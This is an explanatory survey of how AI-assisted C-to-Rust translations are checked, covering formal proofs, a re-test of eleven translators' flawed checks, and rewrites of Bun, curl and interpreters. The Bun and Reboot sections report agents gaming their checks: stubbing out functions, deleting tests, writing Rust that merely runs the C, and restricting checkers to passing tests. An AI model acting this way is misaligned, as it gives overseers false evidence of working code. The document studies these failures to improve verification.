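The developers of the blockchain Monad did this for a rule about how much money an account must keep in reserve (category.xyz, *finding bugs that frontier models miss*). Before anyone had written the code, they modelled the rule in Rocq from a design document and tried to prove that accounts would always be able to pay their fees. Within a few weeks, the attempt exposed a bug in the design. Comparing two programs could not have found the bug at that stage, because no programs existed, and might have missed it later if both followed the same faulty design. The developers later proved that the C++ function was equivalent to their model.

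The same approach could work for translation. Let Allowed be the set of behaviours that a specification permits. If the C source meets the specification and the Rust target refines the source, then

Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S) ⊆ Allowed,

so the Rust meets the specification too, without a separate proof. Undefined behaviour in the C can break the chain, because Beh(S) then includes behaviours that the specification forbids. Somebody therefore has to prove that the C has no undefined behaviour on the permitted inputs.

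The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem nearly provide this, but they apply to compiled code. By that stage, a compiler has usually turned a signed overflow into ordinary wrapping arithmetic, so a proof that the code doesn't crash doesn't rule out the overflow.

Secrecy can also be lost along the chain, even if every input has defined behaviour. Suppose the source may print any number, whatever the user's secret is, so an observer learns nothing from the output. A target that always prints the secret is a valid refinement, because the source was allowed to print that number, but it reveals the secret. This can happen because refinement is checked one run at a time, while secrecy depends on comparing runs with different secrets. A translated messaging library would therefore need its own secrecy proof or a stricter comparison with the source.

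### Writing the specification

Language models are now very good at *vericoding*, which means writing both code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets a given formal specification. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested this on 423 specifications in Lean. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them when it could be called up to 50 times per task, respond to feedback and search Lean's mathematical library.

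Yao also tried having a main agent divide the work among several others. This solved more of the moderately difficult tasks with fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest ones. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, so the benchmark is probably now too easy to measure much. Yao recommends harder tasks drawn from modern code.

The benchmark provides the specifications, so the 95% does not measure how well models write them. It also does not show whether the specifications are strong or weak. If a specification accepted a function that only copies its input, a model that wrote that function would get full credit.

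Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid one, so an invented step wastes time but does no other harm. He predicted that as proofs became easier to produce, the difficulty would move to stating the right specification. A proof checker cannot detect that a specification describes the wrong thing.

In an early example from 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher had Claude Code turn a paper about concurrent programs into Lean. Its most harmful mistakes were rare misunderstandings of the theory that caused no error in Lean. Claude wrote them into its comments and relied on those comments in later work. More than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, and the researcher concluded that only a careful manual audit could show that they were correct. Models have improved greatly since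 then, but a better prover does not remove the need for that audit. The recent projects mostly kept people in charge of this part. Experts chose the theorems for Signal, and the liblzma researchers kept authority over the specifications while agents wrote the proofs.

One way to test a specification before relying on it is to look for a bad program that satisfies it, such as the zlib functions that copy their input. This is mutation testing applied to the specification. Another way is to check that the existing program satisfies the specification on ordinary inputs. If it doesn't, either the program or the specification is wrong, and someone has to decide which. For `sum`, only the function's users can say whether they want the true total or the old answer.

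Andrews and Zhang avoid much of this difficulty by taking the specification from the old code. Their agents, running Claude Opus 5.5, copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. For example, the Lean copy of the function that calculates how many numbers a Python `range` contains keeps C's wrapping 64-bit arithmetic, a detail IRONPROOF's formulas for COBOL lacked. The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting any proof about it, and a second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, about 16% of CPython.

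A line-by-line copy, like an equivalent translation, inherits the original's bugs. But proving theorems about the copy forces the agents to state what each function does in every case, including cases the manual barely mentions, such as an object that changes a dictionary during a lookup of that object. This work has produced 418 bug reports about CPython. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory when someone runs ordinary Python code.

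## How often are translations that passed their checks wrong?

Published success rates nearly always come from a translator's own developers, who test its output with their own checks. Hassnain retested the translations released by eleven such systems and found that every system had released some that behave differently from the original C. In total, 126 translations were defective, and 86 of them had passed the systems' own checks.

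### One tested check among 34

The work began with a survey that narrowed 69 candidates to the 34 translators counted in the first section. In 25 of the 34, the repair loop runs the translation on test inputs, so passing those same inputs afterwards is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Only six of the 25 have reported results on held-out inputs, and two of those six have them for only part of their benchmark. Li and colleagues had found the same practice when they compared ACToR with six other systems. The published pass rates for five of the six came from tests the translator could use, and the sixth had no pass rate.

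Hassnain also looked for developers who had tested the check itself by giving it translations they knew to be wrong. Only Dasu and colleagues had done so, for Heimdall.

Eleven systems come with both the C and their own Rust in a form that others can run as ordinary programs. They include VERT, FLOURINE, Syzygy, C2SaferRust, SACTOR and RustAssure from earlier sections, and ACTOR, by Schesch and Ernst, which translates DARPA's test programs. ACTOR is a different system from ACToR, which uses a second agent to look for differences and which Hassnain did not re-test. Heimdall does not qualify because its programs run inside the Linux kernel.

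### How the re-test worked

For each system, Hassnain built a harness that runs the C and the Rust on the same input and compares everything they produce, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. Fixed scripts generated all but three of the inputs. Integer functions received the smallest and largest values in their range, the powers of two and the numbers on either side of them, and some values in between. Command-line programs ran with single options and pairs of options on a range of files, including empty, binary and very large ones.

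Such a script would find the faulty unsigned `sum` at once if its range reached n = 65,537 (2¹⁶ + 1), the first input that gives a wrong answer. The inputs for FLOURINE's integer functions went up to about a million, so they would probably have included this number, but the inputs for VERT's stopped at 512.

A difference counted only if the C code had defined behaviour on that input. To check this, Hassnain compiled the C with sanitizers, which are compiler features that report bad memory accesses and undefined arithmetic while a program runs. The C had to run without a sanitizer report under both GCC and Clang. It also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels, and with `char` both signed and unsigned, since the C standard leaves that choice to the compiler. Hassnain also excluded inputs that broke a documented requirement of the original code.

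Many inputs can expose the same mistake, so the study counts each faulty mechanism in the Rust as one *defect*, however many inputs it affects. The exclusion rules removed 15 of the 180 candidates. Another four were hangs or build failures, and one had no cause that Hassnain could confirm, which left 160 defects.

Finally, Hassnain used mutation testing to check the harnesses. This meant taking translations that had matched the C code, planting one bug at a time, such as a swapped operator or a constant changed by one, and running the harness again. The share of planted bugs the harnesses caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust to 91% for a system called PtrTrans.

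### What it found

Of the 160 defects, 93 are wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12, the Rust matches a bug fix or a recorded expected output, but the C behaves differently. The last involves shifting a negative number.

The table covers eight of the eleven systems. The last column shows how many planted bugs the harness caught, where the study gives a figure.

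| System | Tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (integers), 60% (arrays) |
| FLOURINE | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% (integers) |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 programs | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 programs | 14 | 1 | – |
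| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 Unix utilities | 3 | 3 | 20% |

RustAssure, Syzygy and PtrTrans each released one defective translation, with no record of whether their check had accepted it. Syzygy's defective translation, of the Zopfli compressor, writes nothing when the input is empty, while the C version always writes a final block. Shetty and colleagues ran a million inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters, so none was empty.

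For some systems, the table gives a minimum share of accepted translations that are wrong. ACTOR's check did not accept 10 of the 36 defective translations, so it accepted at most 139 of the 149 tested. At least 26 of those, or 19%, are defective. The same reasoning gives at least 16% for VERT and 15% for SACTOR. FLOURINE does much better. According to its logs, it rejected 20 of the 286 released files, and Hassnain found no defect in the other 266. Most of the 286 are easy, though, because 185 only access a field of a data structure.

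The table's rows can't be combined into a meaningful overall error rate. They total 123 defective translations out of 980, or about 13%, but 591 of the 980 come from VERT and FLOURINE, so the total mostly describes short functions. The translations range from code that reads a single field to a Unix utility with many options. The harnesses also differ in how many defects they miss, so a low count can mean either good Rust or weak tests. The samples aren't representative even of the systems they come from. SACTOR's developers did not release the translations behind their main results, and ACTOR's 149 are the ones whose interfaces take only numbers and text.

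### How wrong translations got through

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. C2SaferRust's check, for example, ran 47 inputs, and Hassnain ran 8,574. For three of the other five, the check ran an input that exposes the defect but looked at only part of the result.

VERT's translation of a function for hexagonal numbers shows how a check can compare nothing at all. The C returns n(2n − 1). The Rust adds up a series instead:

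```rust
for i in 1..=n {
    result += i * 2 - 1;
}
```

The Rust code computes the sum of the first n odd numbers, which is n². At n = 3 it returns 9, while the C code returns 15. The two agree only at n = 0 and n = 1.

According to VERT's records, this translation passed both random testing and the bounded check. The bounded check is supposed to run the Rust and a reference copy of the C on the same unknown n, then assert that the results are equal. The released code instead runs the Rust on the fixed value 12, then chooses an n that can be 0 or 1 for the reference copy. Execution never reaches the assertion, so the check passes without comparing the results. This is probably because a loop of 12 iterations exceeds the check's limit and, with unwinding checks off, the model checker discards any execution that exceeds it.

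Making the assertion reachable would not have been enough to fix the check. It would have compared a result for 12 with a result for 0 or 1, and so would have rejected a correct translation too. If both versions had received the same n, but still only 0 or 1, the check would have accepted the wrong Rust, because the Rust is correct for only those two values. None of the 90 bounded passes in VERT's records reached its assertion.

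VERT's released random-testing command was no better, because it only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 benchmarks come with any. Hassnain instead used fuzzing that generated new inputs, running it for 30 seconds on each of the 36 defective functions that take plain numbers. It reported failures in 24 functions, but only six of them failed on an input for which the C code's behavior is defined. VERT's records do not show whether its developers replayed saved inputs or generated new ones, so their own runs may have tested more than the released command does.

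C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, the utility that prints the end of a file, has a simpler fault. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, but the Rust version prints the last three lines. The model rewrote the code that reads the `-c` option to store the setting in a new local variable, but the rest of the program still reads the old global one, which never changes. C2SaferRust's log records the rewrite as passing. But when Hassnain ran the system's own 27 tests on the released program, two failed, one because of this defect, so the log evidently does not match the released code.

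The same system's `head` can lose the last, partly filled block of its input, but it passed because the comparison was incomplete. One acceptance test uses a file on which `head` loses 4,095 bytes. That test checks whether `head` reports a write error, so it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that refuses all data, and therefore could not show that bytes were missing. C2Rust's rule-based translation, from which the model started, had neither fault.

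SACTOR accepted a faulty Rust translation of a program that calculates odds in Texas hold 'em poker. One function in the translation is unfinished and returns true for every card. SACTOR's own test exposes the error and prints a failure message, but the test then exits with code 0, which conventionally means success, and SACTOR checks only the exit code.

RustMap's translation of the compressor bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file it writes. The standard `bzip2` program rejects such files, but RustMap's check first runs them through a tool for recovering damaged archives. His2Trans's developers tested one translated library with 14 tests of their own instead of the project's. None of those tests calls `buffer_append_n`, which should add the first n characters of a string but adds the whole string in the Rust version. The project had a test for this function, and the released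 Rust fails it.

For 20 functions, FLOURINE's release contains the first attempt at a Rust translation, which its fuzzer had rejected, instead of the one the fuzzer accepted. The fuzzer had rejected all six defective translations. One of them should pack four bytes into a 32-bit number but adds them up, so 24, 211, 56 and 46 give 337 instead of 775,475,992.

ACTOR's check also worked on the inputs it had. Running Hassnain's harness on 1,129 of those inputs exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. The 26 translations ACTOR wrongly accepted fail in less alarming ways than the hexagonal numbers example. Fourteen differ from the C only in how they read numbers. C's input functions accept " 12" with a leading space, or take the 3 from "3.14" when reading a whole number, while Rust's `parse` returns an error. Another nine crash on invalid Unicode or missing input. Whether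 these failures matter depends on who supplies the input.

### How much weight the counts can bear

Each counted defect has an input that reproduces it, so these translations are almost certainly wrong. The crashes and wrong integer results also depend little on compiler settings. Hassnain re-ran 88 of them with Rust's other build profile (debug instead of release, or the reverse), and 86 still behaved differently from the C code.

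The totals are less certain, because they depend on deciding which differences share a cause and which ones count. A language model made most of these decisions. One author labelled 12 cases without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels gave the same cause for all nine defects in the sample, but differed on whether to count two of the 12 cases. One of those two was a real defect in ACTOR's output that the model had excluded, so the errors do not all inflate the total. Twelve cases are too few to estimate how many of the other decisions would change. Hassnain also added three of the five exclusion rules after seeing the cases they cover, but those three rules removed only three defects.

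The harnesses certainly missed some defects, most of all in C2SaferRust's utilities. Of the 935 planted bugs that survived there and might matter, 619 were in code that the inputs never ran. The harness catches a fifth of planted bugs, but multiplying the nine defects found there by five would not give a reliable estimate of the total, because planted bugs are tiny changes scattered through the program, whereas a model's mistakes occur where it rewrote something.

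The selection could bias the results in either direction. Developers who release their code may be more careful than the other 23 groups, or their errors may have been easier to find. Many of the translations are also old, since VERT, FLOURINE and Syzygy date from 2024.

### Do newer models make the problem go away?

In 2023 a failed translation was usually easy to spot. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on translating 1,700 code samples between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The share of translations that passed the tests ranged from 2.1% for the worst model to 47.3% for GPT-4, the best. About 78% of the failures did not compile, and only 13% ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. The researchers spent 630 hours sorting GPT-4's mistakes into 15 kinds, such as choosing a data type that doesn't preserve the source's behaviour.

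They also found that models failed more often on datasets with more tests per program, and concluded that thorough tests expose more errors. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in difficulty. GPT-4 passed 79% of the translations in a set with about 16 tests per program, but 62% in one with about 13.

Three years later, the translations that unaided agents wrote for Heimdall's programs all compiled, but most were still not equivalent to the C. Translations of short, self-contained functions, however, have improved greatly. When GPT-6 Sol retranslated VERT's C programs, Kim and colleagues found three real errors in 519 translations, all under conditions too extreme for Hassnain's inputs to reach. They neither proved another 30 correct nor refuted them with a valid counterexample. If all 30 were also wrong, 6% of the translations would be wrong, compared with at least 16% of VERT's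 own.

Better models probably account for most of the improvement, because the two samples contain largely the same source programs. However, the samples are not identical, and Kim and colleagues also restricted the permitted inputs by hand for each program.

Translations of longer programs can still be wrong after passing their tests. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language, such as JavaScript) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Their system, Reboot, revised each translation until it passed every test provided, and those tests covered 74% to 88% of the lines of C. The translations then passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests that Reboot had not been given.

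The share of tests that a translation passes is not comparable with the share of translations that are defective. If the failed tests reflect real differences, all six interpreters are defective by Hassnain's standard, even though each passed every test used during translation.

### Wrong answers in scientific code

The same gap appears in other languages. CUDA is the usual way to program Nvidia's graphics processors, and OpenMP lets programmers mark loops to run in parallel on many kinds of hardware. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) tested translations from CUDA to OpenMP for 16 scientific programs. The system makes many variants of each source program that should behave identically, for example by adding unused variables. A model translates the core routine of each variant, and a fuzzer compares the translation with the CUDA version.

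One of the programs simulates neurons. After firing, a neuron cannot fire again for a short time, and the line `ref_time -= dt` counts that time down. One variant of the program had unused variables just before this line. The model removed the variables, which was reasonable, but it also removed the line. The translation compiled and passed all three of the developers' test inputs, the largest of which simulates 500,000 neurons for 50 steps. It failed on an input with 1,280 neurons and a single step, because that size happened to give the neurons starting values that exposed the error.

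The translation of a program that computes convolutions, a basic operation in image recognition, has a bigger error. The CUDA code uses separate row and column numbers to divide up the work. The translation calculates both with the same formula, so they are always equal and the program fills in only the diagonal of its output. For one model, 94% of the translated variants of this program compiled, but none gave the right output on every input. All of the same model's translations of a program that computes vector cross products compiled, and all the ones tested were right, so compiling did not show whether a translation was correct.

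Ludwig and colleagues used specialised models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than current leading models, so their success rates are weak evidence of what is possible now. Variants of one program also tend to fail together, and a single mistake may account for hundreds of failures. For some programs, including the neuron simulation, the original CUDA code failed its own correctness test on certain inputs where the translation passed, so a score of zero for those programs may partly reflect bugs in the source.

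### Correct translations that fail

A check can also reject a correct translation. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, studied this in 6,164 translations between five languages. They inspected 150 of the about 600 GPT-4o translations that had failed their tests. They corrected only the test set-up, leaving the translated code unchanged, and counted a failure as false if the code then passed.

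Some of the causes are mundane. A C program that uses square roots may need the option `-lm`, which tells the compiler to include the mathematics library. A script that leaves it out can report a failure even if the translation is correct. Other benchmarks gave Python programs a time limit suited to C++, which runs faster. In one benchmark, a model had converted the tests from Python to Java and got between 5% and 10% of them wrong.

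Some odd-looking failures are real errors. For example, −7 % 3 is 2 in Python but −1 in C and Java, so a translation that keeps the `%` operator unchanged can give a wrong answer. Rabbi and colleagues count such cases as real errors. They show that false failures happen and why, but they do not report what share of the 150 failures was false. Each of the three inspectors looked at different cases, so we don't know how much they would have agreed.

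Formal checks can also reject correct translations. VERT's check reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that Kim and colleagues proved correct. Such false failures do more harm in a repair loop, because they prompt the model to change correct code. AdaTrans shows how this can produce defective translations. Its repair loop compares the Rust program's output with a list of expected outputs, but for 7 of the 100 problems that Hassnain tested, the original C program does not produce those outputs. Three of AdaTrans's nine defective translations match the list but not the C program's output.

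### Testing the check

Running the tests on the original program first would have revealed AdaTrans's mismatched outputs. Okhravi and colleagues do this for DARPA's benchmark, with an automatic run that confirms the C programs still produce the expected results whenever someone changes the test collection. A formal checker can be tested in a similar way by comparing a program with itself. Dasu and colleagues did this 359 times with Heimdall's checker, which found the two copies equivalent every time.

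A checker that accepted everything would also pass that test, so Dasu and colleagues also tested theirs on incorrect programs. They changed one field of one instruction in a compiled program, ran the result to confirm that the change affected its behaviour, and then used the checker to compare it with the original. The checker caught all 119 of these planted bugs. If it missed more than about 2.5% of such bugs, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 119. They also compared the checker's model of how programs run with the Linux kernel, using ten programs and 200 network packets for each, and found no disagreement.

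VERT's bounded check never reached an assertion, so it would have failed the planted-bug test immediately. Hassnain recommends testing for this directly by replacing the assertion with one that is always false, which takes little effort. Every check should then fail, and any that still passes is vacuous.

The other recommendations are to compare every output on inputs the repair loop never used, to release exactly the files that the check accepted, and to report how the developers tested the check. For a program like `tail`, the outputs include the bytes it prints as well as its exit code. Releasing exactly the accepted files would have removed all six of FLOURINE's defective translations without any change to its fuzzer.

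Planted bugs measure a check well only if they resemble the mistakes that models make, including mistakes that appear only for large numbers, like the overflow in `sum`. For VERT, Hassnain also planted bugs that compute a whole-number expression in low-precision floating point, which gives the right answer for small numbers but starts to fail for large ones. Developers could also test a new check by counting how many of the defects from the re-test it rejects. Those defects are real mistakes by language models, and each comes with an input that exposes it.

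## What happened when whole projects were rewritten?

Most of the translations that Hassnain re-tested were short functions from research systems. In 2026, developers also used language models to rewrite whole projects, including software with millions of downloads a month. None of these developers proved that the new program was equivalent to the old one. They relied on tests, fuzzing and real use, and some errors were found only after people had started using the new code.

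### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs, and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Until this year it was written mostly in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's JavaScript engine frees its own memory automatically, and the team kept finding leaks and crashes where manual and automatic memory management interacted.

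Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how AI agents translated all of Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. The agents ran a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The figures for time, cost and errors therefore come from the party that did the rewrite.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to which Rust construct should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then worked out how long each field of each data structure has to stay valid, which has to be specified in Rust but not in Zig. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for errors, and another applied their corrections. The Rust follows the structure of the Zig so that the team can still navigate the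 code.

None of the code in Bun's Rust rewrite worked at first. *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing it took about two days, fixing roughly 16,000 compiler errors took 12 hours, and fixing the failing tests took about five days. Some agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stubs, and others wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to explain, and both practices stopped within hours.

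The check was Bun's existing test suite. The tests are TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work whichever language Bun is written in. On Linux, 60,624 tests make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the Rust code on 14 May, after every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and reports that the agents skipped or deleted none of them.

At Anthropic's public prices, the work up to that point would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The 11 days exclude a good deal of later work, including 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous fuzzing of Bun's parsers. The first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge.

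One engineer supervised all this, spending most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions. Gergely doubts that another project could repeat the result unless it had an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on an uncertain outcome.

### Errors that got past Bun's tests

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. That is one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, counting only the regressions somebody noticed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The team has fixed all 19.

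One involved an assertion. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates its argument. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, together with everything inside it. One of Bun's assertions contained a call that did necessary work, shown here in simplified form:

```rust
debug_assert!(client_graph.insert_stale(file)? == refresh_index);
```

The call adds a file to the records that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. It ran in debug builds, but release builds omitted it, so updates failed in some React projects. The two lines of code would look almost the same to a reviewer.

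Another regression came from a placeholder value that was never replaced. The Zig code stored long file names in overflow blocks of 2,048, but the Rust version used blocks of 64, with a comment that the right value would follow later. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceed. Few test suites would create enough names to exceed the new limit.

Some errors were small, such as Bun's update command printing the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. This happened because the Rust version looked for colour markers after inserting the name instead of before. Other errors sound minor but were more serious. For example, the Zig code ignored a stray last byte in UTF-16 text, but the Rust library function that replaced it panicked, so one badly formed piece of text could stop the whole process.

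Some improvements also failed the tests. One test required Bun's parser for TOML, a configuration format, to return an error on input nested 25,000 levels deep, because the Zig version would run out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack and parsed the input, so it failed the test. Exact equivalence was not the aim, since Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the first Rust release fixes.

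More regressions appeared once the stable release reached ordinary users. The notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred Sumner, 2026), list 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early, and a download could be cut short if the server closed the connection during an upload. It is unclear how many of the 15 came from the translation, because 1.4.0 also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features, according to the release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). A day after 1.4.1, *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) announced fixes for two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced, so ordinary development was clearly adding errors too.

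Bun can also be tested against Node.js, the most widely used JavaScript runtime, because it aims to run programs written for Node. Bun 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than 1.3 did. For Node's `http` module, it passes 403 of 415, up from 210. These results measure compatibility with Node and are weak evidence of whether the Rust code matches the Zig code. The team used a similar check for a later port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a type checker ported from the Go version of TypeScript's type checker, and reports that it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

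Evidence from production is mostly favourable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, though Anthropic makes both. The database company Prisma tested the Rust version against problems from its own service. One script had passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but it stayed near 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma's database connections also recovered after a server woke from sleep, whereas earlier versions of Bun had locked up.

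Piirainen, a developer who had moved all work from Node to Bun, is less impressed. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed from 7 July onwards, and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision). In one month, Bun's bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. This means agents now make most of the changes to code that agents wrote, so Bun depends on its tests even more than before. None of this shows that the translation was wrong.

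### giflib and the Messages API

Google's security team rewrote giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, in Rust. The aim was to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, according to Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was as fast as the C version, but the AI's translations still needed human oversight.

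An image library suits differential fuzzing well because its main input is a file. A fuzzer can produce millions of damaged files, and the C version's output for each can be compared with the rewrite's. But some of those files will trigger the memory errors that motivated the rewrite. The C version's behaviour is then undefined, so it can't serve as an oracle, and someone has to separate the differences these files cause from real translation errors.

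Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in formal methods, used the same approach for a small Linux parser. Its fuzzer gave each input to the C and Rust versions and compared the results field by field. It found one mismatch, and after the fix, 54,019 runs covering 93% of the paths between blocks of code showed no difference. The developers also marked and documented every place where the Rust intentionally departs from the C, so reviewers can distinguish those changes from mistakes. Bun's parsers could be tested the same way, because the old Zig version still exists and its output could be compared with the Rust version's. The fuzzing that Sumner describes, 100 billion runs so far, appears to use only the Rust version and has led to about 15 proposed fixes.

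Anthropic moved its Messages API, the service through which other companies' programs send prompts to Claude, from Python to Rust. In *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) reports large performance gains. Python is already memory-safe, so memory safety would have been a weak reason to move. Smith concludes that generating code is becoming easier than proving it works, and that teams planning such migrations should put effort into verifying the new system in production.

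There are two common ways to do that. In *shadowing*, the old version answers each live request while the new one receives a copy of the request, and a program compares the two answers before discarding the new version's answer. In a *canary release*, a small share of users gets the new version, and the team watches for errors. Shadowing protects users better, but it works only if handling a request twice does no harm, such as billing a customer twice.

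Shadowing is also awkward for a service built around a language model, because the same prompt can produce different text each time. A fair comparison would have to give both versions the same model output, or check only what should match, such as error codes and the format of the reply. The comparison could then miss real differences in whatever it excludes.

### The two curl rewrites

curl transfers data over the internet, and a great many applications use its library, libcurl. Two Rust versions appeared in 2026, neither from the curl project. Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, discusses both as curl's lead developer. The first, urlx, describes itself as a from-scratch reimplementation. The second, from November, is simply called curl, and its developer claims to have spent $8,600 on it.

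By Stenberg's count, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. The claimed cost seems to be for the same rewrite. If so, it works out to about 5 cents per line of C, a sixth of Bun's figure.

Stenberg's main point is that writing the code once was never the hard part. The agents had an unusually easy task because curl has thorough documentation, thousands of tests, and source code that every model has seen in training, which together amounted to a perfect specification of curl at one moment. While the agents worked, curl's developers merged over 300 commits, including more than 200 bug fixes and a few for vulnerabilities. Neither rewrite has those fixes, and another 200 or so will follow in the next month. Stenberg attributes curl's position to its community and to decades of keeping its interface stable, which no rewrite can show in its first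 month.

The argument is strong against a copy that outsiders maintain. It applies much less to Bun, where the team that owned the Zig code did the rewrite and then stopped developing the Zig version. Nobody has to keep the two versions in sync, and the people who fix bugs now work on the new one. Stenberg also concedes that rewriters could have agents translate each new commit, of which there are about 11 a day. That might well be affordable at these prices, though each translated fix would also need checking.

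Stenberg had no contact with the people behind either rewrite and doesn't know whether they intend more than a proof of concept. A reader of the post objects that counting bugs misses the features developers never attempt because C makes them too risky. Stenberg disagrees, saying that good architecture, tests and tools let developers make bold changes, and that the curl project has never held back a feature because curl is written in C.

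### Reboot: interpreters, one feature at a time

Bun and curl had large test suites, but nobody has published results for either rewrite on tests the agents never saw. Wang and colleagues did publish such results for Reboot, whose six interpreters passed every test the agents were given but, as the previous section described, failed some of the held-out ones. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780 using Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

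Reboot splits the work by feature instead of by function. In mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, for example, support for regular expressions is spread across several files, and its individual functions mean little on their own. So agents remove features from the C program one or a few at a time, keeping a working interpreter at each step. The smallest version of mujs can only print text. Agents translate that version into Rust, then add the features back in reverse order, testing the whole program after each addition. They can reorganise the code as they go, which safe Rust often requires.

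The table shows the results with this method, and the held-out score of the same agents when they translated each program in one piece.

| Program | Lines of C | Hours | Times a person stepped in | Held-out tests passed | Without feature steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk (text processing) | 6,000 | 36 | 1 | 79% | 72% |
| gnu-bc (calculator) | 8,000 | 28 | 1 | 79% | 67% |
| picoc (C) | 8,000 | 46 | 4 | 70% | 49% |
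| wren (scripting) | 8,000 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 86% |
| mujs (JavaScript) | 17,000 | 45 | 4 | 75% | 66% |
| pocketpy (Python) | 23,000 | 90 | 11 | 62% | 49% at best |

On every project except pocketpy, both methods passed at least 99% of the provided tests, so their scores on those tests barely differed. Both translations of mujs passed all 187 provided tests, but on Test262, the official JavaScript conformance suite, one passed 84% of 9,853 tests and the other 36%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their held-out tests, which they wrote fairly quickly, were somewhat easy. If so, the held-out scores in the table overstate how well the translations work.

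A person stepped in 29 times across the six programs, for about five minutes each time and roughly two and a half hours in total, excluding the time spent preparing tests. Seventeen of the interventions explained the task or its rules, such as that passing some of the tests was not enough. Three were design decisions, such as which operating-system functions picoc should drop, and three dealt with crashes or limits. The other six corrected agents' mistakes. One agent, assigned to check mujs, had deleted 21 tests instead of updating them. The agents raised 125 problems in all, and another agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them.

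The worst behaviour came when agents tried to translate pocketpy in one piece. In the first attempt, the translating agent wrote Rust that only ran the original C program. Comparing outputs cannot expose this, because such a program matches the source on every input, so someone has to look at the code. After the system caught it, the managing agent declared the task too complex and gave up. Wang and colleagues removed the option of giving up and tried again. The managing agent then told the checking agents to run only the tests that already passed.

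### TRACTOR and the burden of evidence

DARPA planned TRACTOR before language models could rewrite whole projects. It announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. Their methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their translators and, according to DARPA, publishes the benchmarks, larger milestone projects and tools.

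The first evaluation used short C programs written for it, some with deliberately awkward features. Wallach presents two scores for each team, showing how often translation failed and how closely the Rust resembles what a good Rust programmer would write. As C2Rust and early language models showed, a translator can do well on one and badly on the other. Wallach thought it was too early to call any team a winner or a loser.

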